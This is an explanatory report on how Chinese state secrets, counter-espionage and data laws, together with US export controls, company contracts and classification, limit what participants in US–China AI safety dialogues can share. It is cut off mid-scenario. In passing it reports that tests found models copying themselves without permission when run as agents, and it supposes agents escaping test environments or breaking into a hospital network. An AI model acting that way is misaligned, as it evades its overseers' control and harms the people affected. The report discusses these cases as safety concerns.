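# Western confidentiality, export controls and classification in AI safety dialogue with China

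## What a safety dialogue exchanges and which rules limit it

AI safety dialogue between China and Western countries is the exchange of information about how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and what companies and governments do to prevent it. The participants include diplomats, technology ministry officials, academics and employees of AI companies, and many of them know things they may not freely share. A broad state secrets law binds the Chinese participants. The American and British participants have often signed confidentiality contracts with their employers, must follow rules on exporting technical information, and in some cases have seen test results that their governments classify.

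In official dialogue, governments speak through authorised representatives. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, consists of "non-governmental, informal, and unofficial contacts" between private citizens, as Guest and Williams (2024) put it in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). If some serving officials join in, it is usually called Track 1.5. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a typical unofficial dialogue, in which former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry talked off the record in Beijing for four days, then published joint recommendations. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a similar dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the appeal is that participants can try out ideas while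 their governments keep "total deniability". Organisers sometimes withhold the participants' names as well. According to IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, this helps some people to attend and speak freely, though it may make the meeting less credible.

The American and Chinese governments held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, then none for more than two years. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. In September they added a channel for AI incidents and set the next exchange for November, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. Experts kept talking in the meantime. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of twelve Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West.

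### Six kinds of information

Participants in these meetings can exchange six kinds of information, listed roughly from least to most sensitive: principles, company procedures, evaluation methods, evaluation results, incident details, and model weights or test sets.

Principles are statements about which risks matter and what developers ought to do. In 2023, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of meetings, called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects this and other statements that Chinese and American representatives both joined, including the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments warned of misuse and loss of control. Such statements are meant for publication, so secrecy rules hardly affect them.

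Company procedures are the steps a developer takes before and after releasing a model. For example, a developer may require outside experts to try to make the model misbehave before its public release, a practice known as red teaming. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates shared protocols as one of the easier areas for rivals, because the work is mostly writing down what both sides already know. Several leading Chinese developers have signed safety commitments of this sort, and American ones have published longer frameworks. Discussing procedures can still reveal information about a company's models. Guest and Williams point out that if a company lets slip that it has begun red teaming for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that its models are getting close to posing it.

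An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model can give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An evaluation's method is how testers run it. To find out how well a model would conduct a phishing campaign, for instance, they can simulate the victims' replies instead of sending real emails. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the resumed official talks to cover this kind of information. According to The Straits Times, he wants the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

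Experts disagree about how much information on testing for dangerous capabilities is safe to share. To learn whether a model is capable of dangerous behaviour, testers often have to push it towards that behaviour with careful prompting or fine-tuning (a round of extra training). A good method for testing whether a model can help with bioweapons therefore also partly shows how to get that help. Guest and Williams would mostly confine exchanges to tests of whether a model can evade human control, for instance by copying itself to a server outside its developer's reach, since a rival could hardly use that ability against the other country. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, counts tests for the discovery of new pathogens among the most valuable things to discuss. He would share a technique only if it added far more to safety than to capability,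 such as one that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Where details look too risky, he would discuss only general approaches.

Evaluation results describe how a model performed in tests. An invented example would be that it completed four of ten simulated break-ins with its safeguards switched off. Developers publish some results in a system card, a document reporting a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release. Results for unreleased models are more sensitive because they show how far a company or country has progressed. Guest and Williams warn that a rival that learns of strong AI-enabled cyber defences can put more money into attack, one that learns of a weak spot can target it, and one that no longer has to guess at the other side's capabilities may act more boldly. They also note that deliberately disclosing military capabilities has sometimes calmed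 relations between states, so a government might want to release some results itself.

Incident details cover what went wrong, where and how. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks online by itself, breaks into a hospital's network in the other country. The useful facts would include the time, the flaw the agent exploited and the logs of what it did next. An attacker could also use these facts if nobody has fixed the flaw. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo names unauthorised access by an agent as a likely trigger for a warning between the governments, and says the channel's durability will depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. Public databases would be a poor substitute because, as Bucknall and colleagues observe, they rely on news articles, and much of the useful data may concern incidents that never became public.

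Model weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine what it can do. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. A test set is the questions and answers that an evaluation uses. An example would be a file of several hundred virology problems with worked solutions. Such a file is sensitive because a developer could use it to train a model to pass the test, and because some of the solutions may themselves be hazardous.

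This ordering fits a developer that keeps its weights private, but many developers release models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run and test the model. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe China's models as almost all open source. *Red Lines* (2026), a report that treats Chinese AI as a threat to the United States, counts at least seven capable Chinese developers that release their systems this way. American testers can therefore examine many Chinese models without asking anyone in China, whereas Chinese testers had no such access to Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. Chinese companies thus often disclose more about weights, the most sensitive of the six items, but weights do not show which tests a developer ran before release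 or what it found.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | Who imposes it | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| State secrecy law | The state, through its legislature and the officials who decide what is secret | A researcher at a Chinese state institute describing an internal government assessment |
| Company contracts and trade secrets | An employer or business partner, with courts to enforce the duty | An engineer describing an unpublished safety test |
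| Export control | The exporting country's licensing authority, in the US mainly the Commerce Department | A company sending controlled technical information to a colleague in China |
| Classification | Government agencies, which mark information and decide who may see it | An official tester reporting what a model knows about nerve agents |

State secrecy law and classification do much the same job. Here, "state secrecy law" refers to China's statutes and "classification" to the marking of information by the American and British governments. Commentators disagree about how far the Chinese statutes reach. When the revised State Secrets Law took effect in 2024 and introduced the term "work secret", a commentator in Radio Free Asia's *China's amended secrets law sparks fears over widening state powers* spoke of a chilling effect on everyone. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets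 Law add risks for foreign businesses?* interprets the law more narrowly, as requiring officials, but not businesses or the general public, to keep work secrets.

Newcomers tend to overlook export controls, which can apply to knowledge as well as goods, and even to a conversation inside the United States if a foreign national is listening. According to Bucknall and colleagues, academics who work with people in a rival country may have to check those collaborators against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. Several limits can also apply to the same fact. For example, if an engineer's contract covers a test result that an agency has also classified, the employer's permission would not be enough to share it.

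### Legal bars and choices

People also withhold information or access when no rule requires them to. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a Chinese think tank asked for access and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to refuse. On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export control order that restricted foreign access to Mythos and a related model, so the company then faced a legal bar. MacCarthy and Schonander report both events. The think tank was denied access either way, but the remedies differ. A better argument or some reassurance might persuade a company, whereas a legal bar stays until somebody with authority grants permission or changes the rule.

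A dialogue participant may be barred from sharing information that the institution behind them is choosing to withhold. An engineer who has signed a nondisclosure agreement may not describe the test, but her employer can waive the agreement at any time. Similarly, a government scientist may not reveal a classified finding, though the agency that classified it can usually decide to release it.

Sometimes a developer shares no test results because it has not run the tests. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan says that Chinese companies' testing for the most serious risks is "nowhere near the level" of American companies' testing. He attributes this partly to the many compulsory checks that Chinese regulators already impose, which leave little energy for voluntary ones. If he is right, a Chinese developer that presents no bioweapons results may have none to present, and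 a looser secrecy law or a friendlier attitude would not change that.

### The assumption that Chinese participants cannot speak and Western ones can

Chinese officials may say little in these talks because they distrust American proposals, even when secrecy law allows them to say more. People often assume that the Chinese side cannot speak and the Western side can. It is hard to find anyone who states this outright, though parts of it appear separately. An article in The Conversation (2023) comes close to the Chinese half. According to the article, China's revised anti-espionage law covers any documents or data "related to national security and interests", and the authorities are using it against Chinese nationals who "interact with foreigners in any way". Kimmel, a former American diplomat, makes the weaker claim that China "is hesitant to offer the transparency and restraint that underpin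 arms control", and this hesitancy need not have anything to do with secrecy law. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap.

The limits on what the Western side can share are mostly left unstated. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side "should feel free to share the approaches and tools they have developed", but do not discuss whether an American company would need permission to do so.

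Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, gives a more symmetrical account. Xiao, who helps to run a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, argues that the main obstacles are political and that experts need to be able to meet without fear for their institutions or their future travel. Xiao adds that in both countries the people who understand the most advanced systems work outside the governments that make the decisions. This account challenges the assumption but does not fully refute it, because Xiao does not discuss Chinese secrecy law, and a scholar at a Chinese state university may not be free to criticise it in print. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* offers independent support. It attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that neither government has an institution that combines the skill to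 test models with authority over national security and diplomacy.

Chinese experts speak publicly about AI risk. *China, US Launch AI Dialogue*, a digest of Chinese commentary, includes an essay from one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks that draws on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries. So Chinese participants can discuss principles. Whether they can share more sensitive information, such as test results and details of incidents, remains an open question, and Western participants' freedom to share it needs checking too.

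### Five questions for every case

The same five questions make the cases on the two sides comparable.

1. *What information does the rule cover?* A contract that names one unreleased product leaves more room than a statute about anything that touches the national interest.
2. *Who may release it?* It may be the speaker, the speaker's employer, or an official whom the speaker will never meet.
3. *Can the speaker know in advance what is allowed?* A strict but precise rule leaves a known area in which to talk. Under a vague one, careful people also stay away from subjects that the authorities would have let pass.
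4. *What is the penalty?* Losing a job and going to prison do not deter people equally, and a small chance of prison may weigh more than the near-certainty of a reprimand.
5. *What review exists?* Some systems let a speaker ask for a ruling beforehand, appeal against a refusal or take the matter to a court. In others, the office that drew the line also decides whether somebody has crossed it.

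## China's secrecy laws and an AI safety researcher

Four sets of Chinese rules can limit what an AI safety researcher tells foreigners. The State Secrets Law protects information that an authority has formally classified. The Counter-Espionage Law also covers unclassified material that concerns national security. The Data Security Law restricts sending some data abroad, and rules from 2021 restrict what people may say about unfixed software flaws. Under all four, a researcher can discuss a published paper but can say very little about how a government system works internally. Much of the information that would be useful in a safety dialogue, such as unpublished test results, falls between these two cases, and a researcher often cannot find out alone whether the law allows sharing it.

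### What counts as a state secret

China's legislature passed the revised State Secrets Law on 27 February 2024, and it took effect on 1 May. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) points out that the law went through two readings instead of the usual three. Under Article 2, a matter is a state secret only if it bears on national security and interests, an authority has identified it by a legal procedure, and knowledge of it is restricted to a limited group of people for a set period. So a fact is not a state secret merely because it is unpublished or embarrassing.

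The fields are broad, though. Article 13 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in the National People's Congress' English text, lists major policy decisions, defence, foreign affairs, the economy, science and technology, and state security and criminal investigations. It also covers anything else that the national secrecy administration designates. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen could qualify as a state secret under science and technology if a leak might harm national security or interests.

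The institution that produces information normally decides whether it is secret. According to NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), which prints the full Chinese text beside the earlier version, a staff member who handles the matter proposes a classification, and the head of the institution, or someone the head has appointed, approves it (Article 16). There are three levels of secrecy, depending on whether a leak would cause extremely serious harm, serious harm or harm. Central and provincial bodies, and institutions they authorise, can use all three levels, while city-level bodies can normally use only the lower two (Article 17). Unless other rules set a different period, secrecy lasts at most 30 years at the top level, 20 at the middle and 10 at the bottom (Article 20).

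Outsiders cannot easily look up what is secret. Under Article 15, the national secrecy administration sets the detailed scope, alone or with other central bodies, but it only has to publish the result among those concerned. China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) reports that an implementing regulation in force since 1 September 2024 also requires bodies with classification powers to draw up lists. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* predicts that the 2024 changes will make the scope more certain. That is plausible for an official whose office holds the list, but less so for a university researcher who has never seen it.

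Under Article 25, when an institution is unsure whether something is secret, or at what level, the national secrecy administration or its provincial counterpart decides. A Shanghai institution could ask the city's own secrecy office, since Shanghai ranks as a province. But the article does not mention individuals who are unsure. A lower body that thinks a higher one should classify a matter must protect the information first and ask immediately afterwards (Article 17), so nobody may discuss it while waiting for a decision. If investigators later suspect a leak, the same national and provincial offices determine whether the information was secret (Article 53).

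To discourage excessive secrecy, Article 58 of the law provides for disciplining officials who classify too much, as well as those who classify too little, if the consequences are serious. I still expect officials to err on the side of secrecy, but the law does not reward them for it.

 

### Travel limits on staff with access to secrets

The State Secrets Law restricts foreign travel for people whose jobs give them access to secrets. Employers vet these people, sort them into three grades by how much they handle, and have them sign a secrecy pledge (Article 43). To go abroad, they need approval from the "relevant departments", which must refuse if the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests (Article 45). The 2010 law already contained this rule, before the current concern about AI.

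The 2024 revision tightened the rules for people who leave such posts. For a period after leaving, they may not take jobs or travel abroad in breach of the rules, whereas the 2010 text mentioned only jobs (Article 46). The law does not fix the length of that period, and the duty of secrecy continues after it ends. Staff whose rights suffer under these limits can now receive compensation. China Daily's *China unveils rules for implementing law on guarding state secrets* reports that the implementing regulation also calls for strict checks on people in confidential work.

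These limits depend on a person's post, and the law does not single out AI staff. A safety researcher at a private company with no classified work needs no approval under Article 45, while one at a state laboratory with a defence contract may need it for every trip. If officials advise the first researcher not to travel, their advice has some other basis, and she cannot cite the article's test in reply.

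### Work secrets

Under Article 64, work secrets are matters that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. The October 2023 draft was more specific, covering leaks that would hinder an institution's normal work or adversely affect national security or the public interest. The final text dropped those tests and left the details to separate rules, so the statute alone does not specify how much harm is enough.

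The text is clearer about whose information it covers, and on this point it supports Geopolitechs' narrow reading over the fear of a chilling effect on everyone. Article 64 concerns matters that "authorities or institutions" produce or obtain while carrying out their functions, and Article 7 defines these as state bodies and organisations involved with state secrets. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* similarly finds that the revision mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets, though it advises multinationals that deal with them to take care. The definition would usually exclude a commercial developer testing its own chatbot but could easily include a laboratory that evaluates models for a ministry.

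### Unclassified material under the Counter-Espionage Law

The revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. Inquirer's *China approves wide-ranging expansion of counter-espionage law* reports that documents, data, materials and items related to national security and interests now get the same protection as state secrets. The law does not define national security and interests, and it covers such material even if nobody has classified it. The formal classification procedure that limits the State Secrets Law therefore gives a researcher much less protection here.

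Article 4(3) of the revised Counter-Espionage Law may mostly codify a risk that already existed. According to A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law*, a judicial interpretation already allowed punishment for supplying unmarked material if the person knew, or should have known, that it related to national security or interests. The firm also notes new language that suggests some restraint on investigators' powers.

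The "should have known" test is difficult for a safety researcher because somebody else applies it after she has spoken. Chinese leaders also increasingly describe AI as a security matter. In April 2025 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for counter-intelligence, published a long essay on national security. AI was the only technology he named when discussing technological change, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. The essay does not change the law, but it would make it harder for a researcher to argue that she did not know a model's hacking ability might concern national security.

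### Data and software flaws

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars people and organisations in China from giving data stored on the mainland to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without official approval, in the wording of DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). This plainly excludes foreign universities and AI companies, and seems to exclude UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body. CAISI, its American counterpart, is a harder case because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. A cautious Chinese lawyer might want approval before sending data there.

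Article 31 matters more for ordinary research exchanges. It subjects "important data" to separate rules on transfers abroad, whoever the recipient is. Ministries and regions draw up the catalogues that define important data (Article 21), so the status of a file of test results depends on whether a catalogue covers it. Under Article 24, the state can also order a national security review of how someone handles data, and the decision is final. Large datasets carry a further risk because Article 36 of the State Secrets Law recognises that harmless records may become a state secret when combined.

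Three government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued the rules on software flaws. According to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), a product's maker must report a flaw to the ministry within two days, while unconnected people who come across one are only encouraged to do so. Those who search for or collect flaws may not normally publish them before the maker has taken steps to fix them. They also may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* places the two-day duty in Article 7(2) and the limit on sharing details abroad in Article 9(7).

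These rules allow a Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in an American company's software to tell that company, but not UK AISI or a friend at a foreign university. If a British tester warns a Chinese developer about a flaw in its product, the developer must pass the warning to the ministry within two days. In The Record, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs an American think tank, called this two-day duty "the most troubling part of the law". Katie Moussouris, a specialist in flaw reporting, warned in the same article that a government collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. Western testers who share these worries may not report flaws to Chinese developers, even though no Western rule stops them.

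It is unclear whether a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, counts as a flaw under these rules. The rules cover hardware and software products and appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. An ordinary bug in the program that runs a model fits them more easily. The rules are still in use, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) list them in *Cybersecurity 2026* among the regulations that companies in China must consider.

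| Breach | Penalty for the organisation | Penalty for responsible individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking a state secret (State Secrets Law, Articles 57, 58 and 62) | Discipline for its responsible staff in major cases | Discipline and loss of illegal gains; prosecution if the act is a crime |
| Giving data to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval (Data Security Law, Articles 36 and 48) | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; 1 to 5 million if the consequences are serious | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; 50,000 to 500,000 if the consequences are serious |
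| Sending important data abroad unlawfully (Data Security Law, Articles 31 and 46) | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; 1 to 10 million in serious cases | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; 100,000 to 1 million in serious cases |
| Maker's failure to report a software flaw within two days | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan after a refusal to correct it or severe consequences | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Giving an unpublished flaw to a foreigner other than the maker | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan after a refusal to correct it or severe consequences | 5,000 to 50,000 yuan |

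The Data Security Law figures follow the Chinese text because DigiChina's English version of Article 46 merges the ordinary and serious tiers. The amounts for software flaws come from Duan and Xie in 2021, before China revised its Cybersecurity Law. The State Secrets Law contains no prison terms. Article 62 leaves those to criminal law, so the first row of the table understates the penalties a person accused of a serious leak could face.

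### Three questions at a workshop abroad

Suppose a researcher from a Shanghai laboratory attends a safety workshop in Singapore. If her post gives her access to state secrets, she needed permission to travel. Her foreign colleagues ask her about a published benchmark, unpublished test results and a failure in a government system.

**A published benchmark.** SafeProtein, a real benchmark from 2025, tests whether AI models that design proteins will produce dangerous ones. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two other Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton built it from 429 known toxin and viral proteins, according to AI Safety in China. None of the four sets of rules bars her from explaining what such a paper already contains, and she needs no new approval to do so. If her laboratory counts as an institution under the State Secrets Law, it should have reviewed the paper for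 secrets before publication (Article 35). If an institution decides to release information it had kept secret, official publication also ends the secrecy (Article 20).

A colleague might ask her about details that aren't in the paper, such as which test items the team left out because they were too dangerous, or how an unreleased Chinese model performed on them. She might not be allowed to answer, even though the benchmark has been published.

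**Unpublished results on a company's model.** The researcher might want to share the model's success rate in simulated break-ins. If an authority has classified the result, she may not share it without going through the state's procedure for giving secrets to foreigners (Article 37). If nobody has, the Counter-Espionage Law may still apply, because an investigator could say that a model's hacking ability obviously concerns national security. The data catalogues matter if she wants to hand over the test records. If the results reveal an unfixed software flaw, she may describe it to the foreign maker of the affected product but to nobody else abroad.

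She would need the company's consent in any case if she had promised it confidentiality. If her laboratory falls under Article 35, it would have to conduct its own secrecy review, and it could ask the Shanghai secrecy office if it was unsure whether the result was a state secret. A favourable answer would establish only that the result was not a state secret, and unclassified material could still relate to national security. A careful researcher might therefore describe how the team ran the test and leave out the score.

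**A failure in a government system.** Suppose a city uses a model to sort emergency calls, and the model starts sending ambulances to the wrong addresses. The city may have classified the episode or treat it as a work secret. If her laboratory helped to run the system, Article 40 of the Data Security Law forbids the laboratory to keep, use or pass on government data without authorisation. Separately, the rules on software flaws forbid people who search for flaws to publish details of flaws in systems that operators are using.

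She would first have to go to the city agency. For a state secret, Article 37 refers to further state rules, whereas the 2010 law required approval from a central or provincial department and a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. For a work secret, Article 64 does not specify who can authorise release. It is also unclear whether the law would let her describe the failure if she left out the city's name. A description such as "a model misread addresses when two databases disagreed" would help other developers and expose little, but the statute does not specify how much detail she must remove.

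Chinese authorities may know about the failure even if foreigners never learn of it. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published guidance that sorts AI incidents into four severity levels and, according to AI Safety in China, requires companies to notify regulators of significant ones. The government could use that information in an official exchange, such as the US–China incident channel, without permitting the researcher to discuss it.

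### How officials explain the laws, and what researchers still say

In China Daily's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024), the national secrecy administration says the law was revised in 2024 because the spread of digital technology had made secrets increasingly difficult to manage. Much of the revised text fits this explanation, with new provisions on networks, devices and data. The law's stated aims also include some openness. Article 4 calls for the "reasonable utilization of information resources" and requires officials to disclose whatever other laws require them to. Article 11 of the Data Security Law promises international exchange and the free flow of data, provided that it is secure. These aims may influence how officials apply the rules, but a researcher cannot use them to work out the limits of the vague ones.

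Chinese researchers do publish on sensitive subjects, which strongly suggests that Chinese law does not forbid all discussion of dangerous AI. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab reported that more than half of the 21 models it tested showed a tendency to copy themselves without permission when run as agents. Staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote an article in *Science* with legal scholars, urging Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of their most advanced systems. Alibaba also described its red teaming in a joint report with a standards institute under the industry ministry.

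They also meet foreigners. Lu Chuanying, now at Tongji University in Shanghai, took part in unofficial dialogues with American think tanks while working at an institute backed by local government. In April 2025 he told an audience at Alibaba that China could still cooperate with the United States on AI safety. That same month, Concordia AI brought 25 to 30 experts together in Singapore for a technical workshop on deception and loss of control. It later hosted a delegation in Beijing from a group launched by the UN's disarmament research institute.

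This record is better evidence about public research than about confidential results. Papers that fail a secrecy review never appear, and researchers whose trips officials reject are missing from speaker lists. The published work shows that Chinese researchers can discuss evaluation methods in detail and sometimes report alarming findings. It is much weaker evidence of what they are allowed to say about a company's unreleased model or a failure inside a ministry.

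## US export rules at a joint safety workshop

An American at the same Singapore workshop would also have to be careful about what she said. If she works for an AI company, the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) may determine whether she can explain an unpublished test to a Chinese colleague. The regulations cover goods, software and technical information with both civil and military uses, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces them. They don't restrict published research, and most unpublished safety methods probably don't need a licence either, unless the listener belongs to an organisation that the US government has blacklisted. Hazardous biology and model weights are much harder cases.

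### The test, step by step

A company lawyer would ask whether the information is subject to the EAR, whether it is excluded as published material or fundamental research, whether the government's control list covers it, who will receive it, and whether sharing that information with that recipient requires a licence.

BIS has no authority over information that is not subject to the EAR, so these rules do not restrict whom a researcher shares it with. The EAR defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Detailed instructions for building a test for deception may be technology, but a remark that developers should run such a test before release is not.

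Publication takes most unclassified information out of the EAR. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists several ways to publish, including a public website, a library and unlimited distribution at a conference "generally accessible to the interested public". An invitation-only workshop does not fit that description, so giving a talk there does not by itself count as publication. The section also covers sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, organisers of an open conference, or researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends it to become public once accepted. An American can therefore email such a draft to a co-author in Beijing. Some encryption software and certain files for making guns remain controlled even when anyone can download them.

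Section 734.7 does not require an author to ask BIS before publishing, so an AI company can remove most of its own safety research from export control by posting it online. A Chinese institution covered by the State Secrets Law, by contrast, must review material for secrecy before publishing it.

The exclusion for fundamental research covers work intended for publication. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the text of section 734.8, defines such research as science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the intention to publish is enough, even if no journal accepts the work.

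Companies can lose the exclusion more easily than universities. Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR. Section 734.8 allows a short delay to protect patents, and a check by a sponsor that a paper does not reveal its confidential information. It does not mention review for dangerous content, which is common in AI safety. A company that withholds part of a bioweapons evaluation because it could help an attacker therefore seems to bring that part under export control. The exclusion also covers only what the research produces. If a company lends its Chinese partners an unpublished internal tool for a joint study, they can publish the findings freely, but lending the tool may require a licence.

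Information that neither exclusion covers is checked against the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods, software and technology into numbered entries. The list includes technology for producing dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classed as EAR99 and can usually go to China without a licence. General methods for testing chatbots are probably EAR99.

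Cybersecurity has its own exemptions. Since 2022 the list has controlled technology for developing intrusion software, roughly programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. The control excludes vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. It also excludes exchanging necessary information with such people during a cyber incident. If the American finds a way for a Chinese company's agent to escape its test environment, she may explain it to that company, but the exemption does not cover explaining it to the other guests. China's 2021 rules on software flaws similarly let a Chinese researcher report a flaw to the foreign company responsible for fixing it, but not to a foreign coordinator. Information that the American exemption removes from the cyber entry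 is still subject to the EAR, so a report to a blacklisted company could still require a licence.

The recipient's nationality matters as well as the place. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, taking an item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second a deemed export. An engineer in California who explains controlled technology to a Chinese intern has, in law, exported it to China. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not cover naturalised US citizens or US permanent residents. For everyone else, the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, so an engineer born in Shanghai who later became Canadian is treated as Canadian.

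A conversation in Singapore can be a release too. According to *§ 734.15*, in CustomsMobile's private copy of the regulation, releases include "oral or written exchanges" with a foreign person in the United States or abroad. Showing someone an item counts only if the inspection reveals the technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. A glimpse of a results dashboard would probably not be a release, but showing a slide with the full procedure probably would be.

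Whether the researcher needs a licence then depends on why the item is on the list and where it is going. Even an unlisted item needs one if the recipient is blacklisted or if she knows of a forbidden use, such as work on biological weapons. When the answer is unclear, her company can ask BIS to classify the item or give written advice. This works better for someone with a legal department, as does China's inquiry procedure for state secrets. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil penalties do not require intent. An exporter can appeal within the Commerce Department, but Congress has exempted most of these decisions from ordinary court review.

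### What the Entity List forbids

The Entity List, the blacklist that matters most for AI research, names organisations that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. The government added Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer of language models, in January 2025, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory, in March 2025. Both take part in international work on AI safety. Zhipu signed the safety commitments that leading developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and BAAI helped host that year's Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

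For both organisations, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items that could go to another Chinese laboratory without a licence. Commerce reviews applications with a presumption of denial. An American company therefore needs a licence to send BAAI even a harmless unpublished test procedure, and is unlikely to get one.

The listing does not ban contact. Americans may invite Zhipu's staff to a workshop, debate policy with them and give them any published paper. The list restricts what goes to these organisations, not what comes from them, so Americans may also read BAAI's papers, listen to its unpublished results and download Zhipu's open models. In a technical exchange, American law can therefore leave the listed Chinese laboratory freer to speak than the American company.

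A scientist may attend a Track 2 meeting "in a personal capacity" while drawing a salary from BAAI. An American who gives that scientist unpublished technology would find it hard to argue that BAAI had not received it. The scientist's presence also affects what a speaker can tell the whole room, because anything said to the group reaches the scientist too.

### Where the control on model weights stands

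The Biden administration put model weights on the control list in January 2025, a week before it left office. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a large regulation mainly about the spread of advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the entry covered only the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It excluded closed models that had taken less computing power to train than the most powerful open model. Exporting the weights it did cover required a licence for every country. BIS did not think any existing model met the criteria, but expected some to do so soon.

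The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule would remain in legal effect until Commerce completed the formal steps to repeal it. Harvard Law Review describes the announcement as a rescission, and many people understood it that way at the time. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to keep checking covered model weights against the rule. The government has five years to bring a case, so a company that relied on the announcement could face questions after a change in policy.

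In mid-November 2026 BIS released a new rule that formally rescinds the old one and mostly concerns Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule takes effect only when it is published in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives 19 November as the expected date, but the rule was still unpublished when National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) appeared. The worldwide control on model weights therefore remains in force on paper until publication, when it probably ends. Pillsbury had expected a formal rescission to restore the law as it stood before January 2025, when no entry named model weights.

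That would not free companies to hand over closed weights. Harvard Law Review describes access to weights as "probably a technology release", because the weights and architecture together make up the working model. Without a dedicated entry, the weights of most closed models might count as EAR99, but the Entity List would still apply. Commerce can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence, as it did in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's models.

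### Five offers in Singapore

Suppose the American meets colleagues from a Chinese university that is not on any US list. Her employer has consented, as her contract would normally require for sharing anything unpublished. She offers them four things, then offers one of the four to someone from BAAI.

**(a) A published paper.** She needs no licence to present it, even if the listener works for Zhipu. The only real risk comes from the questions afterwards. If a colleague asks how the team overcame a model's failure to attempt a task, and the paper does not explain it, her answer releases unpublished information.

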